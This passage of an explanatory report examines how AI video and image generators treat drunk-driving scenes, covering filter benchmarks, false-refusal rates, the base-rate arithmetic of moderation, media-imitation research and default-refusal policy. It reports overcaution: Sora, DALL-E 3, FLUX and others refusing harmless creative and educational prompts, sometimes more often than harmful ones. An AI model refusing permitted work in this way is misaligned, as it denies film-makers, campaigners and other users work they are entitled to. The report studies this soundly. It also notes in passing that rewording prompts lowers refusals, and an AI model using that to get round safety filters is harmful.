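The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Testers look for weak points by writing prompts they expect to be difficult, so the rates they report apply to those prompts and don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful videos. ADL's prompts were all about hate and extremism, and there is no reason to expect a filter's record on coded antisemitism to predict its record on drunk driving.

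Judges also disagree, even about the same videos. In the 2024 benchmark, Stable Video Diffusion produced unsafe videos for 86 percent of the illegal activities prompts according to GPT-4o, and 70 percent according to the human volunteers. Jiang and colleagues first tried three AI judges, which all agreed on only 62.29 percent of the videos and sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. The researchers then had three human experts assess all 32,592 videos. The experts all agreed on 96.26 percent, so their results deserve more trust than those of a benchmark with a single AI judge.

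Finally, a company can change its filters at any time without changing the name of the model. Sora 2 came out during ADL's testing and refused 60 percent of the prompts, while OpenAI's previous model had refused none. Research papers take longer, and the first version of Kling was long out of date by the time the SafeGen-Bench results appeared in June 2026.

### What a fair test of drunk driving would need

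A tester could settle much of the uncertainty about drunk driving scenes with modest effort, since they are legal to make and not very distressing to watch. The tester would first need to separate whether the tool produced the scene from whether its company's rules forbid it, two questions that most benchmarks combine.

The prompts should come in pairs that differ only in the drinking. For example, "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night" would be paired with "a cheerful man laughs as he drives home at night". If a tool refused 45 of 100 drunk prompts and 15 of the 100 matching sober prompts, the drinking would account for the 30-point difference. Without the sober prompts, the tester would wrongly attribute all 45 refusals to the drinking. The tester could also use the sober prompts to measure how often the generator makes a sober driver look drunk.

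Some prompts should name the drunkenness and others should only imply it, because this difference changed Cao and colleagues' results so much. The set should also cover depiction, promotion and instruction separately, because the companies' rules treat them differently and one overall percentage would hide that. A few prompts should describe the crash and its victims, to test whether a tool is stricter about these than about comic drunk driving scenes.

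The tester should run each prompt several times, because chance affects both the video and the filter. If a tool lets a prompt through 30 percent of the time, a single attempt will fail 70 percent of the time and suggest that the tool blocks it. The chance of ten failures in a row is under 3 percent. The tester also needs many different prompts, and repeating a few doesn't replace writing more. With 50 different prompts and a pass rate of 40 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 prompts, it is about 7.

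Judges should watch the whole clip with the sound on, without knowing which tool made it. Lai and colleagues hid the tool's identity from their three annotators and shuffled the videos. Judges can't see a fictional driver's blood alcohol level, so they would have to answer a simpler question, such as whether an ordinary viewer would think the driver was drunk. They should answer it before reading the prompt and again afterwards, because the prompt can change their answer. The tester should publish how often the judges agreed.

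A test report should give the date, the model version, the country, the age listed on the account and whether the tester used an app or a developer interface, because each can change the outcome. It should also list first attempts separately from retries, as NewsGuard did. The Markup's test, though about dancing, is a good example of this openness. Its reporters named the exact versions of the four commercial tools they tested, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.5, and explained that they left out open-source models because everyday users were less likely to use them.

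The tester shouldn't publish the full list of prompts straight away, because a company may fix the examples it has seen, as ADL's experience with Sora suggests. If the tester kept half the prompts private and ran both halves again a few months later, the results would show whether the filter had improved on drunk driving in general or only on the published prompts.

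## How often do the filters block harmless scenes?

Some people who ask for a drunk driving scene want to stop others from driving drunk. Road-safety agencies have used such scenes in advertisements for decades, and a generator lets a small charity or police force make one without hiring actors or wrecking a car. A driving school could show learners how a drunk driver drifts out of the lane. Film-makers need these scenes for their plots, and a news outlet might want one for an explainer on a new alcohol limit. A lawyer could use a clip to show a jury how a crash happened, though generators suit this poorly because they invent details that aren't in the evidence.

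Prompts for safety campaigns are more likely to trigger filters than prompts for comedies, because they often have to describe the drinking, the crash and the injured. A campaign has a legitimate reason to request these details, even if it later backfires.

On 6 December 2026, the highway police in the Chinese province of Hunan posted a video that they presented as AI-made, titled *当我们企图驯服AI做交通安全宣传视频* ("When we try to tame AI to make traffic safety videos"). "Tame" might refer to refusals, but it could just as easily refer to the ordinary trouble of getting a generator to follow instructions. The police don't name the tool or mention refusals or drunk driving in the title or caption. The post is evidence that road-safety officials want AI-made safety videos, but it doesn't show that filters block them.

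*This is NOT Professional Medical Advice* (Allen, 2024) describes a student project in which Kendall Allen and a classmate used AI to create two campaigns against drunk driving. ChatGPT suggested slogans and ideas for pictures, and Microsoft's Copilot, which used OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3, generated most of the pictures. One paired a lively party with a car crash that included emergency vehicles and an injured person, and another showed friends raising their glasses on one side and a lone figure in a jail cell on the other. When Allen asked for "more elements that imply drunk driving" in a picture of a car key turning into jail bars, Copilot added a police car.

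Allen reports no refusals, but does describe problems with quality, including misspelled text, a cartoonish style and one version of the crash that was too dark and intense. The prompts made clear that the pictures were for a safety campaign, which may have helped them pass the filters. However, none of the pictures Allen describes shows a drunk person at the wheel, and Allen mentions only a script for the video part of the campaign.

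### What users complain about

The best-known complaints about a video generator date from October 2025, when OpenAI tightened Sora's filters days after launch. Users had filled the app with other companies' characters, such as SpongeBob and Pikachu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more control, and users noticed stricter filters straight away. For 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, a reporter typed "Dracula hanging out in Paris" and Sora refused, citing "similarity to third-party content". It also refused Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the earliest Mickey Mouse. Anyone in the United States may use the original versions of all three characters, but later film versions can still be under copyright, and checking the prompt can't show which version the generator will draw.

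Almost 300 people replied to one Reddit thread about the change. One wrote that Sora was now "flagging 90% of my requests", according to 404 Media. Others called the app "more restrictive than North Korea", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Already Melting Down Into Outrageous Drama*. The 90 percent figure is one angry user's estimate, and nobody knows what he had asked for. People whose videos went through had less reason to post, and some of those complaining probably wanted the very characters OpenAI had just decided to protect. Many of the videos protesting the new filters featured Lego figures, so the stricter system apparently let some protected designs through.

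These complaints, which were mainly about copyright, show that a company under legal pressure can tighten its filters within days and affect people whose requests are unrelated to the dispute. The complaints aren't evidence of how Sora treated drunk driving scenes.

Deliberate rules also block some harmless scenes. *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's rules for the developer interface in October 2025. OpenAI allowed only content suitable for people under 18, promised a setting to lift this limit later, and rejected uploaded pictures with human faces. A film-maker's bloody crash scene could therefore be refused even when the filter was working as intended. The filter also made more random errors. In another thread, *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a user described trying to make a video three times from nearly identical pictures. Sora accepted the first two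 attempts and blocked the third.

A University of Chicago study by Gao and colleagues covers more tools, but it deals with text and images, not video. In October 2024, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They found 5,185 posts and kept the 1,123 about moderation of creative work or moderation in general. They randomly selected 130 of these posts, with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers classified each one. The posts covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and Copilot's image generator.

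Gao and colleagues found examples of all six tools blocking clearly malicious requests, such as pornography and scams, and complaints that five of the six had also blocked harmless ones. One user couldn't ask DALL-E for a "headshot", presumably because the word can also mean a bullet to the head. Another couldn't get a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but succeeded with two other superheroes. Users of all six tools complained that the filters ignored the context of creative work. Writers of horror and historical fiction had violent material blocked, and some pointed out that television shows such material every evening. A screenwriter could make the same argument about a drunk driving scene.

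"Five of six" is a count of tools, not a measure of how often each one made mistakes. The search words also favoured posts by people a filter had blocked. The study is better evidence of how false refusals affect users. One former DALL-E user received so many unexplained warnings that he became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using it. Another waited five months to recover an account. In the University of Chicago's summary of the research, Gao warned that such moderation could change what people choose to express. Refusal rates don't include the requests that users never make because of this.

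### What researchers have measured

The most detailed measurement concerns image generators. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,600 prompts that look harmful but aren't. Most came from harmless questions written to test chatbots. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn these questions into image requests and removed any it classified as harmful. They then kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. They tested five systems on up to 200 harmless prompts from each of nine categories, along with a matching set of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each system refused.

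| Image generator | Harmless, illegal activities | Harmful, illegal activities | Harmless, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 48.0 | 58.9 | 29.1 |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 42.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 74.0 | 67.0 | 51.7 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 72.5 | 58.4 | 35.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

FLUX and the website version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. Either system, for example, might refuse a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes but accept a scene of real smugglers planning theirs around a map in a warehouse. The second prompt is more harmful, but the first sounds more like a request for instructions. Filters that react to such surface features would have trouble telling a film against drunk driving from one that celebrates it.

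Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that one model already tended to refuse, so their rates are probably far higher than ordinary users would experience. The systems they tested are also old by now. The rates also depend on what counts as harmless. The researchers treated a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque as harmful because it showed a real-world crime, but similar acts in a video game could count as harmless. By that standard, "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night" might be a harmful prompt, even though most companies' video rules probably allow it. A drunk driver in a safety campaign would more plausibly count as harmless.

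Newer moderation models still make many of these mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tested six of them on 428 harmless pairs of pictures and text in which one part could look unsafe on its own. The best model, PerceptGuard, wrongly flagged 42.52 percent of the pairs, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.27 percent. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that stops an image generator partway through if the picture seems to be turning unsafe. The researchers trained the monitor on 200 OVERT prompts and tested it on 1,600 others, and it still wrongly stopped some harmless prompts.

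The error rate is much lower for requests unrelated to risky subjects. In Cao and colleagues' streaming test, every request the prompt filter wrongly blocked was about a risky subject: an amateur boxing match, a life drawing class and a slaughterhouse filmed for a report on the food industry. A road-safety film resembles the slaughterhouse report because both use unpleasant scenes to inform people.

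Extra context didn't always make a block less likely. Cao and colleagues found that, among requests that implied something harmful without naming it, the filter blocked 24.0 percent of those that went straight to the harmful scene and 64.0 percent of those that opened with an ordinary one. These requests had a harmful aim, so the blocks were correct, but a screenwriter who opens in a cheerful pub before the drive home might be blocked for the same reason.

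Commercial video tools also differ widely. Sora 2 refused far more of Lai and colleagues' robot scenes than Veo 3.1 did, and far more than OpenAI's figures for acceptable videos would suggest. OpenAI has since disclosed less about false refusals, at least for images. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has a category for wrongdoing and gives the share of unsafe images that the safeguards blocked or missed, but not how often they blocked acceptable ones.

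### Why most blocks can be wrong

When forbidden requests are rare, a larger share of a filter's blocks are wrong. Suppose a generator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 break a rule. The filter catches 90 percent of those, or 900. It also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 19,980. Only 900 of its 20,880 blocks are correct, about 1 in 23.

The general formula is:

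correct share of blocks = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Here p is the share of requests that break the rule, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and w is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. In the example, p is 0.001, c is 0.9 and w is 0.02, which gives 0.043, or 4.3 percent.

Moving the threshold changes both c and w. The next table uses the same million requests, with invented rates for four settings of one filter.

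| Setting | Forbidden requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Misses | False refusals | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 97% | 5% | 30 | 49,950 | 1 in 52 |
| Strict | 90% | 2% | 100 | 19,980 | 1 in 23 |
| Loose | 70% | 0.5% | 300 | 4,995 | 1 in 8 |
| Very loose | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 1 in 3 |

Each step towards strictness wrongly blocks more harmless requests per extra forbidden request stopped than the step before. Going from very loose to loose stops 200 more forbidden requests and blocks about 20 more harmless ones for each one stopped. That ratio rises to about 75 from loose to strict, and to about 428 from strict to very strict.

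If 100,000 of the million requests broke the rule instead of 1,000, the strict setting would correctly block 90,000 requests and wrongly block 18,000, so five blocks in six would be correct. Test sets often contain a large share of forbidden material, which makes a filter look far more precise than it would be on a service where such requests are rare.

A company's rule also affects this share. If it forbids every drunk driving scene, all requests for one count towards p. If it forbids only scenes that promote drunk driving, p shrinks, and many of the remaining harmless requests look almost identical to the forbidden ones. The narrower rule is fairer to film-makers and safety campaigners, but harder for a filter to apply accurately.

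A filter can have a low overall error rate and still wrongly block one group far more often than others. If 500 of the million requests came from people making films against drunk driving, and the strict filter wrongly blocked 40 percent of them, that would be 200 refusals, or 1 percent of the filter's 19,980 false refusals. The overall rate would still be about 2 percent, so a company that tracked only that rate would not notice that its filter was failing these filmmakers.

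### Ways to block fewer harmless scenes

In the threshold table, a single score decides whether each request is blocked. A company can do better by using a fast check to flag requests and a slower, more accurate one to decide which of those to block. In the invented example, the slower check would examine only the 20,880 flagged requests. If it cleared 90 percent of the harmless ones and mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the forbidden ones, false refusals would fall from 19,980 to 1,998. Misses would rise from 100 to 145, and three in ten blocks would be correct.

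Cao and colleagues' experiment supports this design. When their lightweight score could stop a video by itself, it wrongly stopped 4.4 percent of 225 ordinary videos. When the score could only refer videos to a larger model for a decision, the combined system wrongly stopped only one, or 0.4 percent. It also let through less harmful footage, an average of 2.35 frames per unsafe video instead of 6.61. Because a false alarm now led only to an extra check, the researchers could set the first threshold much lower. One error in 225 is too few to give a precise rate, and the true figure could be as high as 2.5 percent.

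Gao and colleagues recommend that companies tell blocked users which rule they may have broken and at what stage, give them a way to appeal, and publish any list of forbidden words. Only five of the 14 tools whose policies they studied clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, not individual refusals. Runway now lets users flag wrong decisions, which is a step in this direction. Publishing the forbidden words would help people trying to evade a filter as well as honest users, but it would reveal little for a subject like drunk driving, where synonyms are easy to find.

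The researchers also suggest that when a filter may well be wrong, the company should show a warning, blur the result or change it instead of refusing. A warning would suit most drunk driving scenes. Changing the scene is riskier, because a safety campaign that needs a drunk driver might get a sober one.

Cheng and colleagues measured this problem by having Gemini reword harmless prompts about illegal activities. Refusals fell from 48 to 2 percent for Imagen 3 and from 74 to 3 percent for DALL-E 3 on the website, but only 44 percent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, generally preserved the meaning, while replacing the sensitive words often changed it. A prompt for a road-safety film is therefore more likely to preserve the intended meaning if it states the film's purpose and keeps the word "drunk".

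Gao and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to let users adjust filters for different tasks. To limit abuse, a provider could offer this only to people with a clean record and add parental controls. A production company could then enable crash scenes for a road-safety film without loosening the filter for everyone else. However, a new customer with an equally good reason would not yet have a record.

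## Do scenes of dangerous behaviour lead viewers to copy it?

The case for blocking clips of a fictional drunk driver depends largely on whether viewers copy what they see. Research on films, games and advertising suggests that making risky behaviour look attractive leads some people to take slightly more risk. But most of that research relies on laboratory tests or on what teenagers report about themselves in surveys, and very little of the research is about drunk driving.

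The broadest review, *The effects of risk-glorifying media exposure* (2011), by the psychologist Peter Fischer and colleagues, pooled the results of 88 studies with more than 80,000 participants, on subjects including smoking, drinking and reckless driving. On average, people more exposed to media that glorified risk scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on measures of risk-taking. A randomly chosen person from the more exposed group would therefore outscore one from the other group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the media made no difference.

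Video games had larger effects than films, music or advertisements. That weakens the case against generated clips, which people only watch. The effect was also larger when the content matched the risk that the researchers measured, as with racing games and dangerous driving, so a drunk driving clip should affect drunk driving more than it affects smoking.

The average combines evidence of very different quality. Many of the studies were correlational, and teenagers who enjoy risk may choose riskier films. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different media at random, but they seldom measure real conduct. Apart from some experiments on drinking, earlier ones mainly tested how readily people thought about risk or how they reacted to simulated traffic, according to *The higher they go the harder they could fall* (2019). People's attitudes to risk are only weakly related to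 the risks they take.

Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. Research on violent games gives reason for caution. Earlier meta-analyses reported correlations of about 0.2 between violent games and aggression, but *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* (Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) found no effect on aggressive behaviour. Aggression isn't the same as risk-taking, but the two fields use similar methods.

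### Racing games in the laboratory

The experiments closest to dangerous driving use racing games. *The effects of video racing games on risk-taking* (Stollberg and Lange, 2020) describes a series of them that Fischer and colleagues published in 2007. Participants played either racing games in which they had to break traffic rules to win, or neutral games. They then watched films of dangerous traffic situations and pressed a button when they would give up a manoeuvre such as overtaking. Those who had played the racing games waited longer, which is scored as a greater willingness to take risks.

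Fischer's group then looked for the cause. In *The racing-game effect* (2009), they reported that the effect appeared only when the game rewarded traffic violations, and only in people who played, not in those who watched someone else play. A person scrolling past a drunk driving clip is much more like those who watched.

Stollberg and Lange repeated the comparison with 120 people, most of them students. For 25 minutes on three consecutive days, half played games that rewarded offences such as driving on the wrong side of the road, while the other half played racing games in which crashes damaged the car. The first group took more risks in the button test, by about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 2011 average. But the researchers had also told the second group to follow driving norms, which may explain part of the difference. Both researchers worked at the University of Regensburg,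 where Fischer had also moved, so the replication isn't clearly independent.

The increase in risk-taking seemed to come from feeling skilful. Games that rewarded offences made players feel more skilful, and players who felt more skilful took more risks in the test. Watching a ten-second clip doesn't give people that feeling.

There is some evidence that passive viewing can also affect behaviour. *Exposure to Movie Reckless Driving in Early Adolescence* (Kostermans, Stoolmiller and colleagues, 2014) mentions an experiment in which people who had watched film scenes that glorified risk drove more riskily in a racing game straight afterwards. But a crash in a racing game injures no one, so the result may not apply to real roads.

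### Reckless films and real driving

Kostermans and colleagues studied teenagers' driving over several years. In 2003, researchers telephoned 6,522 Americans aged 10 to 14 and asked which of 50 popular films they had seen. Coders had already counted the characters who drove fast and carelessly, about one in ten of the total. Six years later, the 1,630 participants with enough driving experience for the analysis answered questions about their own driving.

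Teenagers who had seen a larger share of reckless characters in films reported more reckless driving, even after the researchers adjusted for income, school performance, the number of films watched and sensation seeking (a taste for thrills). The next table compares teenagers near the top of the range with those near the bottom, first for exposure to reckless film drivers and then for sensation seeking. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

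| Behaviour in the past year | Share who admitted it | Odds ratio, reckless films | Odds ratio, sensation seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the speed limit | 84.1% | 1.98 | 3.37 |
| Sped through a yellow light | 75.3% | 1.54 | 2.16 |
| Tailgated | 31.1% | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| Drove without a seat belt | 29.0% | 1.16 | 2.78 |
| Weaved through traffic | 27.7% | 1.48 | 2.02 |
| Crossed a double line to overtake | 13.6% | 1.28 | 1.55 |

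An odds ratio can make the difference between two groups sound larger than it is. If 80 percent of the teenagers with little exposure had broken the speed limit, a ratio of 1.98 would mean that about 89 percent of those with high exposure had done so.

The films had no clear link with careless mistakes such as failing to give way. That fits imitation, because people can hardly copy a lapse of attention the way they can copy a decision to speed. But Kostermans and colleagues didn't know how far each teenager drove, and someone who drives more has more chances to do each thing in the table. Nearly two thirds of the original group had also dropped out by the final survey. The study is reasonable evidence of a small link but can't show that the films caused it.

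A study of speeding tickets comes closer to showing cause and effect. Anupam Jena, a physician and health economist at Harvard, and two colleagues examined 192,892 tickets from Montgomery County, Maryland, from 2012 to 2017, when three *Fast and Furious* films about street racing came out. They compared the three weekends before each release with the three after it. The average ticketed speed rose from 16 to 19 miles per hour over the limit, but the number of tickets did not rise, according to Harvard Medical School's *Risky Business*. Jena suspected that the films made people who would have sped anyway drive faster.

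Cases of driving more than 40 miles per hour over the limit rose most. Jena said they more than doubled, while Harvard Medical School's *Movies Glorifying Fast Driving Cause Real Life Speeding* gives the rise as nearly double and places the cases within two miles of cinemas. That location is the best evidence that the films contributed. But the study covered one county and three films, all released in April or May, when better weather could also lead people to drive faster. The researchers also looked at weekends after *Hunger Games* films, which don't glorify driving, but most of those opened in November.

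An earlier study by Vitaglione, which Kostermans and colleagues summarise, found more accidents and injuries from aggressive driving after televised NASCAR races, but only five days later. Vitaglione suggested that the races' influence built up over those days. Simple imitation does not easily explain such a long delay, and the result could also be due to chance.

### Drinking on screen

Researchers have studied film scenes of drinking more than scenes of drunk driving, and their surveys consistently find a link between drinking scenes and teenage drinking. Waylen, Leary and colleagues surveyed 5,163 British 15-year-olds for *Alcohol Use in Films and Adolescent Alcohol Use*. Those who had seen the most drinking in films were 1.7 times as likely to binge drink as those who had seen the least, and 2.4 times as likely to drink every week, according to the University of Bristol's *Alcohol use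 in films linked to adolescents’ drinking habits*. But the researchers measured film viewing and drinking at the same time, so teenagers who already drank may have preferred those films.

Two further results make imitation more plausible. *Alcohol consumption in movies and adolescent binge drinking in 6 European countries* reports a link between seeing drinking in films and binge drinking, which remained significant in five of the six countries after the researchers allowed for drinking by friends and family, among other things. Smoking in films had no such link with binge drinking, although one would be expected if rebellious teenagers simply watched more adult films. *The effect of alcohol advertising, marketing and portrayal on drinking behaviour*, a review of studies that followed young people over time, describes a study in which each additional hour of drinking seen in films was associated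 with a 15 percent higher likelihood of having tried alcohol one to two years later.

Experiments have been less conclusive. In one, Dutch students watched an hour of the comedy *What Happens in Vegas*, either with its drinking scenes or with those scenes edited out, while researchers measured how much alcohol they drank. *Immediate effects of alcohol marketing communications and media portrayals on consumption* (Stautz, Brown and colleagues, 2016) pooled six experiments on drinking in films and television, with about 600 students. Students who saw the drinking drank 0.16 standard deviations more, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 less to 0.37 more, so a modest effect is possible but not established. Alcohol advertisements did increase drinking slightly, by 0.20 standard deviations.

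Stautz and colleagues also found that drinking scenes affected viewers' reported attitudes to alcohol. Researchers who measured only attitudes could therefore have found a clear effect even though the effect on drinking was uncertain.

Generated clips may be more like what people post online. Psychiatric News' *When young people see alcohol content on social media their use increases* describes a meta-analysis of 46 studies that linked alcohol posts by ordinary users to heavier drinking and more favourable attitudes among young people. Causation could run in either direction, since people who drink a lot tend to have friends who post about drinking.

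### Studies of drunk driving itself

No known experiment has shown people a drunk driving scene and then measured whether they later drove drunk. Researchers couldn't ethically let participants drive drunk, but they could use a simulator or ask participants how willing they would be to drive drunk.

Two surveys come fairly close to answering this question. A 2012 study by Hull, Draghici and Sargent followed more than 5,000 American teenagers for four years. Those who played games for mature audiences, such as *Grand Theft Auto III*, became more rebellious and more drawn to thrills, and these traits were linked to a willingness to drink and drive, according to Medical News Today. The same year, Beullens, Roe and Van den Bulck linked watching music videos to later driving after drinking among Flemish teenagers. Neither study measured how many drunk driving scenes the teenagers had seen, and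 the results could reflect a general taste for risk as easily as copying.

### What makes viewers more likely to copy a scene

Whether viewers copy a character's behaviour depends most on what happens to the character, judging by a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura. He showed 66 young children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than children who saw the adult rewarded. Children who saw no consequences copied it about as much as those who saw a reward. The prompt "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night" normally produces a clip with no consequences. On this evidence, such a clip could encourage copying as much as one in which the driver is praised.

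Bandura then offered the children treats for repeating what the adult had done, and the differences between the groups disappeared. Seeing the adult punished had stopped the children from copying the attack but not from learning it. This distinction is less important for drunk driving, which takes no special skill. But a clip could change how acceptable or risky the act seems.

Viewers are also thought to copy people like themselves. In an experiment on exercise, Fox and Bailenson (2009), in *Virtual Self-Modeling*, showed people a virtual figure running on a treadmill. Those who saw a figure with their own face running reported more exercise over the next day than those who saw a stranger's figure running or their own figure standing idle. Apps with reusable likenesses can produce this kind of image. But the effect may not extend to drunk driving, because many people already want to exercise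 more and need only encouragement, whereas few want to drive drunk. The Washington Post columnist's friends also showed him getting arrested, which Bandura's results suggest would discourage copying.

Realism seems to matter less than one might expect. As Jena noted, one *Fast and Furious* film had its heroes parachute their cars out of a cargo plane, and ticketed speeds still rose after the films came out. Realism may matter more when viewers treat a scene as evidence of what other people do. Unlike a cartoon, a believable clip of a neighbour driving home drunk suggests that drunk driving is common and that people get away with it.

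Repetition could strengthen that impression. *Psychological effects of risk glorification in the media*, a later review by Fischer's group, lists ways media could influence people, including by getting them used to risk and making it seem normal. The film surveys are consistent with this, but they measured exposure over years, so they don't show the effect of a single clip.

### When a warning makes the danger look attractive

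On 26 June 2026, Hong Kong's Correctional Services Department posted an AI-generated anti-drug music video featuring a virtual pop group called Obsession. *China's Surreal AI-Generated Anti-Drug Ad Accidentally Made Drugs Look Cool* (Wright, 2026) reports that each of the four singers represented a drug. The one for crystal meth introduced herself with "I'm Icy! Take a snort from me", and the one for cocaine promised energy and a clear head. The singers eventually turned into haggard old men and ended up in a jail cell, but the cheerful part lasted much longer than the warning.

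Viewers complained that the video seemed to promote drugs, and the department took it down a day later. A replacement lasted only hours, according to RTHK's *CSD vows improvement after video backlash* (2026). Wright reported that its narrator wrongly told viewers they wouldn't go to jail for taking or selling drugs. The department apologised on Facebook and promised to review how it produces social media posts, as Marketing-Interactive reported in *Why did HK's 'Obsession' campaign get lost in translation?* (2026). An official said the department's own production team had made the video and hoped to reach young people through a format they liked.

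Nobody measured whether the video made anyone take drugs. One commenter wrote that it made him want to try a few bites of each, but that was probably a joke. The case does show that a well-meant warning can still consist mostly of what makes the behaviour attractive. In Bandura's terms, the video showed the punishment, but anyone who stopped watching early would have seen only the reward. A comic clip of a drunk driver that ends in an arrest has the same weakness.

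Campaigns against drunk driving have a better record, though advertisements may not be the only reason. Elder, Shults and colleagues (2004) reviewed eight of the better studies of these campaigns and found a median fall of 13 percent in alcohol-related crashes, but the campaigns ran alongside other measures, such as visible police enforcement. Yadav and Kobayashi (2015) reviewed a larger set of studies and found no clear reduction in alcohol-related injuries or deaths.

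Frightening people seems to help a little. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled studies of frightening messages on many subjects and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they included a way to avoid the danger. For drunk driving, that could simply mean showing someone calling a taxi. Elder and colleagues found no clear difference between campaigns that stressed legal penalties and ones that stressed human consequences, so a campaign may not need to show a gory crash.

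Emotional messages can still backfire with some audiences. Agrawal and Duhachek (2010) found that anti-drinking advertisements designed to evoke guilt or shame could make people who already felt that emotion more inclined to binge drink. The researchers suggested that these people defended themselves by deciding that the message didn't apply to them.

Entertainment can also set a good example. From 1988, a Harvard project persuaded writers of popular American television programmes to include designated drivers, who stay sober to drive their friends home. Alcohol-related road deaths fell over the following years, but laws and policing were changing too, so the programmes' effect is unknown.

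### Do the findings apply to AI-generated clips?

No known study has measured whether AI-generated scenes of dangerous conduct change what viewers do. The findings on reward and punishment probably apply, because they concern what happens in the scene rather than how it was made. The weak results for passive viewing probably apply too. The figures from film surveys don't transfer directly, because a child who sees dozens of films gets to know the characters over many hours, while a generated clip may last ten seconds.

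Because such clips cost little to make, someone could see many more drunk driving scenes than film and television have shown. That depends on what the feed recommends and what people would otherwise be watching. If the clips replace films with the same kind of scene, total exposure may hardly change. Jena mentions a similar possibility for violent games, which could even reduce crime by keeping players busy.

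Personal clips could be more influential because viewers may identify with a familiar face and because friends' behaviour affects what seems normal. The research on alcohol posts is relevant here, but unlike a real photo of a friend drinking, a generated clip of him driving drunk isn't evidence that he did it. If viewers think the clip is real, it could make drunk driving seem more common among their friends. A clear label might weaken that effect.

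Someone who writes the prompt chooses the scene, which makes them more active than an ordinary viewer. But unlike someone playing a racing game, they don't practise the driving or win anything for it. Researchers haven't tested whether making a drunk driving clip affects people more like playing such a game or more like watching a video.

Even a good experiment could miss an effect large enough to matter. Suppose 1 percent of viewers would drive drunk in the next month anyway, and watching a drunk driving clip raises that to 1.01 percent. Among a million viewers, that would be 100 more drunk drivers. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group. If the clip doubled the rate to 2 percent, about 2,400 per group would be enough. A study of ordinary size could therefore rule out a large effect, but not a small one across a very large audience.

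## Should generators refuse such scenes by default?

Companies have to choose a rule for drunk driving scenes before anyone knows whether the clips make viewers drive drunk. One option is refusal by default, which blocks every such scene unless an exception applies, such as education. Another is to allow scenes that only depict drunk driving and refuse those that promote it, teach it or harm a real person. A third is a graduated rule that depends on the user's age, whose face appears, how realistic the clip looks and who will see it.

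Most people who argue publicly about video guardrails are worried about deepfakes. Few of them mention dangerous conduct, and their arguments apply only partly to a fictional drunk driver.

### Refusing unless an exception applies

The most forceful demand for caution was Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to Sam Altman dated 10 November. J.B. Branch, who wrote it, asked OpenAI to remove the model from the app, the website and Microsoft's service for developers, and to pause until it had worked out firm limits with lawyers, civil rights groups and democracy advocates.

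The letter is about deepfakes, harassment and disinformation, not dangerous driving. Its examples include unauthorised videos of the actor Bryan Cranston and fetish videos of women who had shared their cameos. A clip of SpongeBob cooking meth comes closest to dangerous conduct, but Branch raised it as a copyright problem. Withdrawing a whole product also goes much further than refusing one kind of scene.

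Branch's general argument does apply here. He told the Associated Press that many of Sora's problems were "design choices that they can make before releasing" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*). OpenAI restricted videos of Martin Luther King and Cranston only after King's family and an actors' union complained, and Branch objected that this helps only the famous. A family that has lost someone to a drunk driver has much less influence over OpenAI than a film star. On this view, a company should start with strict limits and add exceptions later.

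Public Citizen accepted that Sora's "fun" videos had some social value but thought the damage to trust in visual evidence far outweighed it. That is a serious argument against fake news footage, but it has little force against a comedy sketch about a drunk uncle, which nobody would use as evidence.

Common Sense Media complained that Sora's lighthearted clips of dangerous acts came with no safety warnings or crisis resources. Qustodio's *Is Sora 2 safe for kids?* also warns that dangerous stunts set to upbeat music could desensitise teenagers, though Qustodio sells parental-control software and benefits from parents' worries. Both were writing about teenagers. Common Sense Media recommended that teenagers not use Sora, which doesn't imply that a generator should refuse these scenes to adults. Its complaint about missing warnings suggests that adding them would help.

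None of these groups has asked for exactly this rule, but there is a reasonable case for it. A broad ban is easier for a filter to apply, and most users would lose little, since someone who can't have a drunk driving joke can ask for a different joke. Film-makers and safety campaigners would lose more, because they would depend on the exceptions working.

### Allowing depiction

The best case for allowing depiction comes from Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour. When ChatGPT gained a new image generator in March 2025, she explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. She was writing about still pictures and offensive content, not dangerous acts.

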